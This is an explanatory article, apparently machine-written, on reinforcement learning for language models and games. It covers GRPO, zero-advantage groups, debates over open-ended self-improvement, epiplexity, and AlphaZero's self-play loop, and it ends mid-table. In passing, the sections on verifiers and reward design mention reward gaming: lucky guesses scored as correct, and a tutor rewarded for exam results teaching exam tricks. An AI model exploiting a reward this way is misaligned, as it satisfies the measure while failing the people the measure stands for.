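# Self-play, priors and curricula in reinforcement learning progress

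## How reinforcement learning learns, and when it gets no signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It attempts a task, receives a score, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behavior more likely. It doesn't need examples of correct solutions, provided its attempts can be scored. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go, Atari games and the video game Dota 2 at a very high level. Since OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025), it has also been a central stage in training language models to reason through mathematics and code.

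Because reinforcement learning needs no worked solutions, some researchers hope it can keep producing new abilities by itself. Others think it depends heavily on what people supply beforehand and alongside it. The disagreement starts from how the method learns. It uses differences in score among the system's own attempts, so it learns nothing when they all score the same.

### Rollouts, rewards and the policy gradient

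A *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose an *action*. Here it is a neural network that takes in the current situation and gives a probability for each possible action. In chess, the actions are the legal moves. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, such as one game, and the *reward* is the number that scores it, say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The network's behavior depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers written as θ. Training changes θ to increase the average reward.

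The usual method for language models is the policy gradient, which goes back to REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992. The policy produces some rollouts. For every action in them, calculus gives the direction in which to nudge θ so that the same action becomes more probable in the same situation. The algorithm multiplies that direction by a number for how well things turned out, and takes a small step. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on language-model training, puts the update in one line, which in its most common form reads:

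$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, the $\nabla$ term is the direction that raises this probability, and $A$ is the *advantage*, or how much better the rollout scored than the expected average. The update makes the action more probable if $A$ is positive and less probable if $A$ is negative, and it leaves the policy unchanged if $A$ is zero.

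The raw reward would also work in place of the advantage, but it is noisy. Suppose a chess program has a 95% chance of beating a beginner, and it wins. The reward is 1, but the advantage is only 0.05. If the program had only a 10% chance of winning, the advantage would be 0.9. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimization, proves that subtracting a baseline such as the expected reward leaves the average update unchanged. In practice, subtracting it makes learning faster and steadier.

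The rules of the game, or whatever else turns actions into rewards, drop out of the derivation because they do not depend on θ. The learner therefore needs no model of its task and only has to try actions and collect scores. However, it can directly reinforce only the actions that appear in its rollouts.

### A language model as a policy

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its knowledge comes from *pretraining*, in which developers train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a *base model*, which is a policy even though it wasn't built with rewards in mind. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the actions are the tokens in the model's vocabulary, and a rollout is a complete written answer. The reward usually comes once, at the end, and the simpler algorithms give every token in the answer the same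 advantage. In a 2,000-token solution, a mistake at token 300 gets the same advantage as the recovery at token 900, and the difference between them shows only over many rollouts.

In earlier training of chat assistants, the score came from a *reward model*, a second neural network that imitates human judgements of quality. Mathematics and programming allow a stricter check by a *verifier*, a program that checks the answer automatically. If the task is to sum the primes below 20, the verifier extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77. If the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the verifier runs the code on inputs whose outputs are known. A match earns 1 and anything else 0, though Lambert notes that some setups give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

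*Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) named this arrangement *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The model samples several answers to each of many questions, an update makes the correct ones more likely, and the cycle repeats on the same questions, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) defines the goal as maximizing the expected reward over all prompts. When the reward is 0 or 1, the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer.

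Verifiers sometimes reject correct answers and sometimes accept wrong ones, a distinction drawn in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Awkward notation is one cause of these errors. To avoid it, *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, adapts about 17,000 mathematics problems so that every answer is a whole number. For example, a problem whose answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$ would now ask for $a+b+c$. This rewriting doesn't help with lucky guesses, which earn the same reward of 1 as a sound derivation if the verifier checks only the final answer.

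### GRPO: scoring answers against each other

To compute an advantage, the algorithm needs to know what score to expect on the problem at hand. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard method, trains a second network to predict it. That network is typically about as large as the policy itself, and it is hard to train when the only reward arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

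$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one of eight answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. With four correct, the values are +1 and −1. With seven correct, the one wrong answer gets −2.65. The rarer outcome in a group always gets the larger advantage, positive or negative. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation favours questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. The drawback is that a single success on a hard problem then counts for less, with one correct answer in eight getting +0.875 instead of +2.65.

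When DeepSeek first used the method, it sampled 64 answers per question from a set of about 144,000 questions and scored them with a learned reward model rather than a verifier. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the easier GSM8K.

GRPO also limits how far the policy moves. A *clip* stops rewarding further change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, within one round of updates. This restricts rare tokens most. The DAPO team worked out that a token at 1% can climb only to 1.2%, while one at 90% is effectively uncapped. A *KL penalty* pulls the policy back toward a frozen reference copy, though many recipes for reasoning models, including DAPO, drop it. The original formula also averages over the tokens within each answer before averaging across answers, which gives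 each token in a long answer less weight and introduces a length bias. Researchers have proposed many fixes, but GRPO remains a standard point of comparison. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (August 2026) compares its method with GRPO and two related methods, DAPO and GSPO.

### When every answer gets the same score

Suppose all eight answers are wrong. Every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are 0, and the numerator of the formula is 0 for every answer. To avoid dividing zero by zero, programmers add a small constant to the denominator or set the advantage to 0. Either way, each answer's direction in the update is multiplied by zero, so the eight answers contribute nothing to the change in θ. The same happens when all eight answers are correct, because each reward is 1, the mean is 1, and the difference is again 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning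 Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a zero-advantage group and argue that the problems from which a model has most to learn are the most likely to form one. One wrong answer may fail at the first step and another at the last, but a score on the final outcome cannot rank them, as *TRCA* (2026) points out for tasks with many steps.

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $G$ attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all succeed with probability $p^G$. With a 1% success rate and 8 attempts per group, every attempt fails in about 92% of groups ($0.99^8 \approx 0.92$). With a 50% success rate, the attempts all fail or all succeed in only about 0.8% of groups ($2 \times 0.5^8 \approx 0.008$).

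| Success rate on the problem | Uniform groups, 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 1% (or 99%) | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 10% (or 90%) | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | practically none |

Increasing the group size eightfold, to 64 attempts, takes eight times the computation. This helps when 1% of attempts succeed, but barely helps when 0.1% do. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, only about one group of 64 in every 157 contains a correct answer.

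Other baselines have much the same problem. If a PPO value network predicts a 30% chance of success, each of eight failures gets an advantage of −0.3, and the update makes all eight less likely. But there are endlessly many other wrong answers, and the update does not steer the model toward a right one. Once the network learns that every attempt at the problem fails, its prediction and the advantage both become 0.

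Uniform groups are common in real training. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), on models that carry out multi-step tasks, about 40% of the rollouts in a batch had zero advantage. Such rollouts also dilute the signal from the others, because the update is an average over the whole batch. If half the rollouts contribute nothing, the step is half as large. Stopping some rollouts midway cut the zero-advantage share to about 28% and made the gradient 1.16 times as large, close to the 1.2 expected from the larger share of rollouts that contribute. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect with 190 problems on which a small mathematics model had got all 512 attempts right or all 512 wrong. On these problems the advantage vanished, and the KL penalty dominated what remained of the update.

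It is harder to establish whether this holds back the finished model. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems with no correct rollout and relative performance. But a better model will fail fewer problems completely whatever made it better, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The DAPO team tested an intervention. The share of all-correct problems had risen during training, so they threw out every group that was all correct or all wrong and kept drawing problems until the batch was full. Added to four other changes, this raised the score on AIME 2024, a math competition, from 42 to 50.

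With this kind of filtering, the model must still write out every answer before the filter can discard it. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to avoid this extra computation by estimating difficulty beforehand. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that, with a fixed group size, the filter discards hard problems most of the time and narrows training to those of medium difficulty. Filtering keeps the batch useful for training, but it doesn't help the model learn from problems it cannot yet solve.

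### Four ways to restore a difference

In *self-play*, the learner or copies of it supply the opponents or problems it learns from. A chess player who faces only much stronger or much weaker opponents gets the same result every game. A copy is equally strong, so the learner keeps winning some games and losing others. Similarly, a learner that writes its own problems may be able to replace those it has mastered.

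When no attempt succeeds at the start of training, the policy needs a *prior*, which is anything that shapes it before reward arrives, such as its architecture, demonstrations or pretraining. A chess program that moves at random will still finish games and win some of them, but a language model that chose its tokens at random would in practice never write a correct solution. Pretraining raises the model's success rate far enough above zero for it to learn from reward.

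A *curriculum* is a rule that decides which tasks the learner practises at each stage of training. If the model would fail every attempt at a problem, the curriculum can hold that problem back until practice on easier ones has improved the odds. It can also drop problems that the model always solves. This keeps practice near the point where the model succeeds as often as it fails. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the upper limit on the gradient is highest at that point.

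A *training incentive* is any behaviour that the reward or the update rule favours, whether or not the designer intended it. It can separate answers that a right-or-wrong score leaves tied. If one failed program passes six of ten unit tests and another passes none, partial credit ranks the first higher. A penalty on long answers can also break a tie. The policy then moves toward the behaviour that scored higher, so a length penalty favours shorter answers whether or not they are correct.

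## The claim that reinforcement learning alone can improve without limit

Some people who built the best-known reinforcement learning systems believe the method can improve a learner indefinitely, provided the learner has a rich enough world to act in. How plausible this is depends on what "without limit" and "alone" mean.

### What counts as open-ended

Researchers call a process *open-ended* if it keeps producing things that are new and interesting. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave the idea a mathematical form. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, for instance the policies that a training run passes through. An observer who has seen the first $t$ artifacts tries to predict a later one, number $T$, and makes an error of size $\ell(t,T)$. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

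$$\text{Novelty:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{Learnability:}\quad \forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Novelty means that whenever the observer stops learning, some later artifact will be harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the history always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. A television showing random static soon stops being novel, because the observer learns that every pixel is random and its prediction error stops changing. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels continues to surprise the observer, but it isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

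The definition requires less than improvement "without limit". Suppose each artifact is a skill score and the observer always predicts that skill will stay at the last level seen. Three simple learning curves then give the following results.

| Skill after $T$ rounds | Course of training | Open-ended by the definition? | Fixed ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(T,100)$ | Rises to 100 and stops | No | Yes |
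| $1-1/T$ | Always rises, never reaches 1 | Yes | Yes |
| $\log T$ | Slows down, but passes every level in the end | Yes | No |

On the middle curve, the observer's error is $1/t - 1/T$. It grows with $T$ and shrinks with $t$, so both conditions hold even though skill never passes 1. Improvement without limit requires the stronger property that skill eventually passes any given level, as it does in the bottom row. Gains slow there too, so slowing gains don't prove that skill has a ceiling. Over a finite stretch of noisy training, the two lower curves can be hard to tell apart.

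Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon. One is AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with about 25 billion task variants. It keeps gaining new abilities for about a month of training, after which novelty starts to level off because neither the tasks nor the network is rich enough to sustain it. A learner can also keep changing without improving, by cycling among the same few strategies.

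### Noughts and crosses, and Go

In noughts and crosses, self-play can improve a policy only up to a limit. Each of the nine squares is empty, a nought or a cross, so there are at most $3^9 = 19{,}683$ boards. Once a policy plays perfectly, every game against its own copy is a draw and the advantage is zero.

Go is finite too, so a perfect strategy exists, but the game has roughly $2\times10^{170}$ legal positions, too many for any program to work through. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, as open-ended for human experts. It wins with moves that professionals would rarely play, the professionals improve by studying those moves, and further training produces policies that beat them again. An oracle who already knew the perfect strategy, and measured each policy by its win rate against that strategy, would find none of this novel. AlphaGo would also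 stop being open-ended for an average player, because its play would become too strange to learn from. Self-play in Go can therefore remain open-ended to people for a long time, even though there is a limit to how well the game can be played. But it only improves play at Go, and Hughes and colleagues say that self-play of this kind cannot by itself discover science or technology that combines insights from different fields.

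### What "alone" leaves out

"Alone" could mean without human data, without tasks that people designed, or without a reward that people designed. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor for Go, chess and shogi, trained without human games, but people supplied the rules and set the reward for winning at +1. AdA selects its training tasks from a range that its designers defined. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes formal mathematical proofs, started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more. Language models trained with RLVR usually depend on people in all three ways, because they train on human text, on problems that people chose, and with a verifier that people wrote.

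AlphaZero's success supports the claim that a learner does not need human examples. It provides much less evidence about a learner that must also find its own problems and decide what counts as solving them.

### The optimistic argument

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that maximising even a simple reward takes many abilities in a rich environment. They imagine an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it may need to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying tools and perhaps set up a pebble company. An agent that maximised this reward well enough would therefore have perception, language and social skill without being rewarded for any of them. Silver and colleagues think many other rewards would lead to much the same abilities.

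The hypothesis in "Reward Is Enough" describes what a successful agent would be like and leaves open how to make one. The paper separately conjectures that powerful agents learning by trial and error in complex environments will in practice develop such an agent's abilities. Its main example is AlphaZero, which received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no separate reward for good openings or endgames, and learned to play both well. The paper allows agents to start with some built-in knowledge, since a newborn gazelle may need to flee from a lion before it has had any chance to learn. It doesn't guarantee that learning will be fast, and it accepts that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

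Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, add an argument about data. Imitating people can make a system competent at what people already do, but new theorems and inventions aren't in the human record, and the most useful human data is running out. A fixed recipe for synthetic data wouldn't help for long, because a strong learner would soon outgrow it. An agent that learns from experience, by contrast, gets into new situations as it improves and so produces new data. Silver and Sutton expect rewards to come from measurable results in the world, such as exam scores, energy use or the strength of a material. They think the time is right, now that agents can operate computers and run code. They describe AlphaZero as having shown "potentially unlimited scalability" with network size, experience and thinking time.

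In a talk reported by Physics World, Silver illustrated the idea with a sped-up video of a baby crawling around a room and picking up toys. He has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, whose stated goal is to build a superintelligence that learns endlessly and discovers the foundations of all knowledge by itself. Although the company is a large bet on the argument, its founding is not evidence that the argument is correct.

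### Rewards, exploration and simulators

The 2021 paper quickly drew criticism. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), found its thesis so vague that it was almost meaningless, and complained that the paper repeated it instead of offering specific evidence. He has a point about the hypothesis, because if an environment makes some ability necessary for high reward, then an agent that earns high reward has that ability more or less by definition. The conjecture about learning could more easily be wrong. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects even the hypothesis and argues that reward maximisation fails to explain much of natural intelligence, including knowledge, language and imitation.

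The optimists also need a source of suitable rewards. Many things can be measured, but choosing the right measure is hard. A tutoring system rewarded for exam results can earn more reward by teaching exam tricks. Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that combines several signals to fit the user's goal and adjusts the combination when the user is unhappy. They admit that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment between the reward and what people want. Their proposal also brings people back into the design of the reward, so in that sense the agent no longer learns alone. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object to compressing everything into a single number. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one number can represent a weighted mix of goals, although somebody or something must still set the weights.

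Exploration is a harder problem, since reward can reinforce only what the learner has tried. If founding a pebble company took twenty correct decisions in a row, and the agent had a 10% chance of making each one correctly, it would succeed on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts. Silver and colleagues reply that a good agent can learn from more than the final reward. It can learn to predict future reward, which gives it feedback along the way, and it can build a model of its environment or watch other agents.

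POET, a system that Hughes and colleagues discuss, provides some experimental support. It trains a population of agents, each on its own evolving terrain, and occasionally moves an agent to another terrain. Agents trained this way eventually cross terrains that agents can't learn to cross through direct training. Easier terrains can therefore prepare agents for harder ones, but POET draws its terrains from a family defined by people, and progress must stop once the agents can cross them all.

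Most of reinforcement learning's famous successes took place in simulators, where a game takes few resources and the program can start again at once. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that these agents never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world. AlphaProof could generate a hundred million proofs because a computer checks them. A hundred million one-day laboratory experiments, run one after another, would take about 270,000 years. Silver and Sutton note that drug trials can't finish overnight, and suggest that such delays may slow AI self-improvement. Their partial remedy is a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts the results of actions and corrects itself as real observations come in. This reduces the number of real trials, but the agent still needs some to find out where the model is wrong.

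### The case for priors

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, tells the history differently in *The Second Half* (2025). He divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors, and says that researchers spent decades on the algorithm while almost ignoring the priors. OpenAI first planned to turn games, websites and eventually the whole digital world into training environments. This approach produced strong results in Dota 2 and with robotic hands, but it never came close to solving web navigation, and an agent trained in one domain didn't transfer to another. Yao concludes that the missing piece was language pretraining, which has nothing to do with reward.

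Yao's own early work shows that pretraining wasn't sufficient either. In 2019 he trained GPT-2, an early language model, to play text adventures. It needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and couldn't transfer what it had learned to a new one. He believes later progress came from letting models reason before they acted. Reasoning adds endless possible thoughts to choose from, which could make a good choice less likely. If one of two boxes holds $1 million, a random choice is worth $500,000 on average, but adding endless empty boxes reduces that to nothing. Yao thinks reasoning still helps because the human text used in pretraining covers similar situations, which guides the model towards useful thoughts.

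Yao's account fits the arithmetic of exploration well, but it is a history, not an experiment, so it can't separate the effects of models, data and computing power, which all grew over the same years. It also explains how learning starts better than it explains where learning ends. Silver and Sutton could accept that human text gives a learner its start and still maintain that the learner must go beyond that text.

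Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in the October 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that reinforcement learning is terrible, but everything else is much worse. His criticism is about how well the method learns, and it leaves open whether anything can replace it.

### Can self-play create information?

A more theoretical objection is that self-play can't teach a learner anything new, because the rules and the training algorithm already determine the result. Two standard measures of information seem to support this. *Shannon entropy* measures how unpredictable a random source is, and applying a fixed function $f$ to the source's output $X$ can't increase the entropy: $H(f(X)) \le H(X)$. *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. Given the random seed, a short program can print AlphaZero's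 network by running its entire training. By this measure, the network's millions of parameters contain hardly any information.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, think that this misses what AlphaZero learned. Both measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out the best move in every position from the rules of Go alone. A real player can't do that in any reasonable time, so it gains something by learning patterns that make good moves quicker to find.

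Their alternative, *epiplexity*, measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Imagine describing a data set $x$ in two parts: a model $P$, and then whatever the model fails to predict. The total length is

$$|P| + \log_2 \frac{1}{P(x)}$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the model in bits. Among the models that the observer can afford to run, choose the one that makes the total shortest. The length of that model is the epiplexity, and the remainder is the *time-bounded entropy*, which is noise as far as this observer can tell. A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because no model beats guessing, and neither do a million zeros, because a tiny model predicts them all. A large collection of expert chess games has more, since a bigger model repays its own length by predicting the moves.

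Finzi and colleagues also estimate it roughly as the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 3 bits per token to 1 over a million tokens, the area is a million bits. On pure noise the loss can't fall, so the estimate is close to zero.

Conway's Game of Life shows how computation can produce structure of this kind. A few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and moving shapes such as "gliders" appear, though the rules don't define them. An observer with unlimited computing power would simulate every cell, but a limited one does better to learn what the shapes are and how they behave.

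The result depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, points out that a simulator can teach a risk model about crises, but that the epiplexity of the simulator's output can collapse if the learner also receives its code. This makes sense if the learner has enough compute to run the code. AlphaZero had the rules of Go from the start but still had a great deal to learn, because working out perfect play from those rules would take more compute than anyone has.

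*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that computation alone can generate useful training data. It reports that a model trained only on the output of self-generated programs got better at predicting natural text, images and music. Epiplexity is therefore an answer to the objection that self-play can teach nothing. But the structure may not be useful for a particular task, as Finzi and colleagues stress, and the supply may run out, as it does very quickly in noughts and crosses.

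## How AlphaZero improves at board games without human games

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. It combines self-play with *search*, which means working through possible continuations before choosing a move. Both ideas were decades old by then, and earlier programs show what self-play could do before search became part of training.

### Checkers and backgammon

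In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as the piece advantage, and the program adjusted the weights from experience, partly by playing both sides of the board. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn, within 8 to 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who programmed it. But Samuel had chosen the features and fixed the sign of the piece advantage himself. With the sign reversed, he noted, the program would have improved at "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose pieces. He also tried scoring schemes that ignored the usual checkers concepts, but none worked. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he admitted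 that the program still couldn't outplay checkers masters.

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM around 1990, used a small neural network to estimate the outcome of a backgammon game from any position. Both sides played the move with the best estimate. The network was trained by *temporal-difference learning*, which adjusted the earlier estimate towards the later one after each move, and the last estimate towards the actual result at the end of the game. For example, if White's estimated chance of winning goes from 60% to 70% after one move, the 60% was probably too low.

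*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes backgammon networks that started with random weights and a plain description of the board. After 200,000 games of self-play, the best of these networks played at a strong intermediate level. It roughly matched Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, which had learned from expert games using hand-made features. Tesauro then gave TD-Gammon the same features, and later added more training and a shallow search. Version 2.1 finished a 40-game session one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion. The version that came close to the best humans therefore used human-designed features as well as self-play.

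Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, produced a competitive backgammon player with a much cruder method than TD-Gammon's, without temporal-difference learning. They started with a network whose weights were all zero, played it against slightly altered versions of itself, and moved its weights towards those of the versions that won. This suggests that much of TD-Gammon's success came from the game and the well-matched opponent, and less from the learning rule. Backgammon suits self-play because the dice force even a weak player into varied positions.

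### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

Go programs had been stuck at about strong amateur level for years before DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used two neural networks. A policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts, and then improved by policy gradient. A value network learned to predict the winner, using games that the policy network had played against itself. AlphaGo chose each move with a search that combined the two networks. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, recalls that experts had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away.

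*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., *Nature*, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which dropped the expert games used to train AlphaGo and trained a single network from random weights using only its own games. AlphaZero followed within two months, simplifying the procedure and applying it to chess and shogi as well. The main change from AlphaGo was that search also ran during training and supplied the targets the network learned from.

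### The training loop

The network takes a board position $s$ and returns $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for every move. The value $v$ estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

Before each move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For every move $a$ at every position $s$ in the tree, it stores the network's probability $P(s,a)$, the number of visits $N(s,a)$, and the average value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions reached through that move. One *simulation* is a walk down the tree from the current position. At each step it takes the move with the largest total:

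$$Q(s,a) \;+\; c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that have a high probability but few visits, and the constant $c$ sets the strength of this preference. When the walk reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program then adds 1 to the visit count of every move along the path and updates the averages with the new evaluation. It reverses the evaluation's sign at alternate levels because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

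AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move in training, and AlphaZero ran 800. The visit counts then become a new set of move probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 1$, a move that received 30% of the visits has a 30% chance of being played. AlphaGo Zero used this setting for the first 30 moves of each training game so that the games would differ. After that, it played the most-visited move each turn.

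The same network plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules give the result $z$, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. AlphaZero also allows 0 for a draw. Every position in the game then becomes a training example $(s, \pi, z)$, and the network learns by reducing the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) \;+\; k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

AlphaZero trains its network to minimize a loss with three terms. The first pulls the network's value estimate towards the game's actual result, the second pulls its move probabilities towards the search's visit counts, and the third keeps its weights small to prevent overfitting. The improved network guides the search in the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats.

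AlphaZero can learn a good move from a game it lost, because its training target for choosing moves comes from the search at each position. The game's result directly affects only the value estimate. The simplest policy gradient, by contrast, treats every move of a lost game as bad.

### One search with three moves

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Move C is a sacrifice that the network underrates. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every position below A evaluates to +0.1, every position below B to −0.1 and every position below C to +0.5, and set $c = 1$. Unvisited moves start with $Q = 0$, and the first simulation takes the most probable move. After ten simulations the table looks like this:

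| Move | Network probability | Visits | Average value | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 8 | +0.10 | 0.211 | 0.311 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | −0.10 | 0.316 | 0.216 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.316 | 0.316 |

C has just overtaken A, so the eleventh simulation tries C and finds a value of +0.5. C gets most of the visits after that, although the exploration term still causes an occasional visit to A or B. After 100 simulations, A has 14 visits, B has 4 and C has 82. The network is then trained to raise its probability for C from 10% towards 82%.

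For a standard output layer, the gradient of the policy term is $p - \pi$, so training raises the score for C in proportion to 0.72 and lowers the scores for A and B in proportion to 0.46 and 0.26. If the network valued the position at +0.1 and the game ends in a win, the value term adds a squared error of $(1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.81$, and training raises the estimate.

The search can also miss a good move. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.001, its exploration term reaches only $0.001 \times \sqrt{1600} = 0.04$ after 1,600 simulations. If the other moves' totals stay above 0.04, the search will never try it. To guard against this, AlphaGo Zero mixes 25% random noise into the probabilities at the root of the tree during training. If a fifth of that noise falls on the neglected move, its probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.05, and the search will almost certainly try it.

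### Why the loop improves play

Each visit to a move lowers its exploration term, and the search always visits the move with the highest total. In a long search, the totals of the moves it keeps visiting therefore end up nearly equal. Call this common total $\lambda$, write $N$ for the number of simulations, and solve for the visits:

$$1+N(a) \approx \frac{c\,P(a)\sqrt{N}}{\lambda - Q(a)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(a) \;\propto\; \frac{P(a)}{\lambda - Q(a)} \ \text{ (approximately)}$$

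The search thus multiplies the network's probability for each move by a weight $w(a) = 1/(\lambda - Q(a))$, which is larger for moves with higher values. Reweighting in this direction can't lower the average value of the chosen move, since

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[Q] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_P(w,Q)}{\mathbb{E}_P[w]} \ge 0$$

In the example, choosing by the network's probabilities gives an average value of 0.08, and choosing by the visit counts gives 0.42.

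The policy improvement theorem extends this from one position to the whole game. If a player switches to choices with an equal or higher average value at every position, it will do at least as well from every position against the same opponent. AlphaGo Zero repeatedly makes such a switch and trains its network to reproduce the new choices, which Silver and colleagues describe as approximate *policy iteration*. The theorem does not strictly apply, because it assumes accurate values and a fixed opponent, while the network's values start out random and its opponent keeps changing.

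The game results make the values more accurate over time. Near the end of a game, the search reaches finished positions, which the rules score exactly, so it can find a win that is one move away even with a random network. The positions just before those wins then get better value estimates, which help the search one step earlier, and accuracy spreads backwards through the game. The way AlphaGo Zero's play developed is consistent with this. After 3 hours of training it grabbed stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours it showed the fundamentals of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. Human beginners study "ladders", which are long capturing sequences, early on, but AlphaGo Zero learned to read them only much later in training.

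Playing an equal opponent keeps the results informative. If a player wins with probability $p$, the variance of a ±1 result is $4p(1-p)$, which is 1 when $p$ is 50% and only 0.04 when it is 99%. Self-play keeps the win rate near one half, so the results stay useful for training the value estimate, at least until near-perfect play turns most games into draws, as in noughts and crosses.

A program playing against itself wins about half its games whether it is a beginner or an expert, so its win rate doesn't show whether it is improving. AlphaGo Zero therefore tested each new network in 400 games against the best one so far, and adopted it only if it won more than 55%. A new network that was only as good as the current best would score that high by luck about 2% of the time. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used its latest network for self-play, and it still improved.

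Beating the previous version does not guarantee progress against other opponents. Earlier researchers had worried that self-play would cycle through the same strategies or forget what it had learned. Silver and colleagues saw neither problem in their training curves. Training the network on positions from the latest 500,000 games, instead of only the newest ones, may have helped. Even so, strong Go programs can have weaknesses that an unusual opponent exploits.

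### Results in Go, chess and shogi

| Program | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol | 100 wins, 0 losses |
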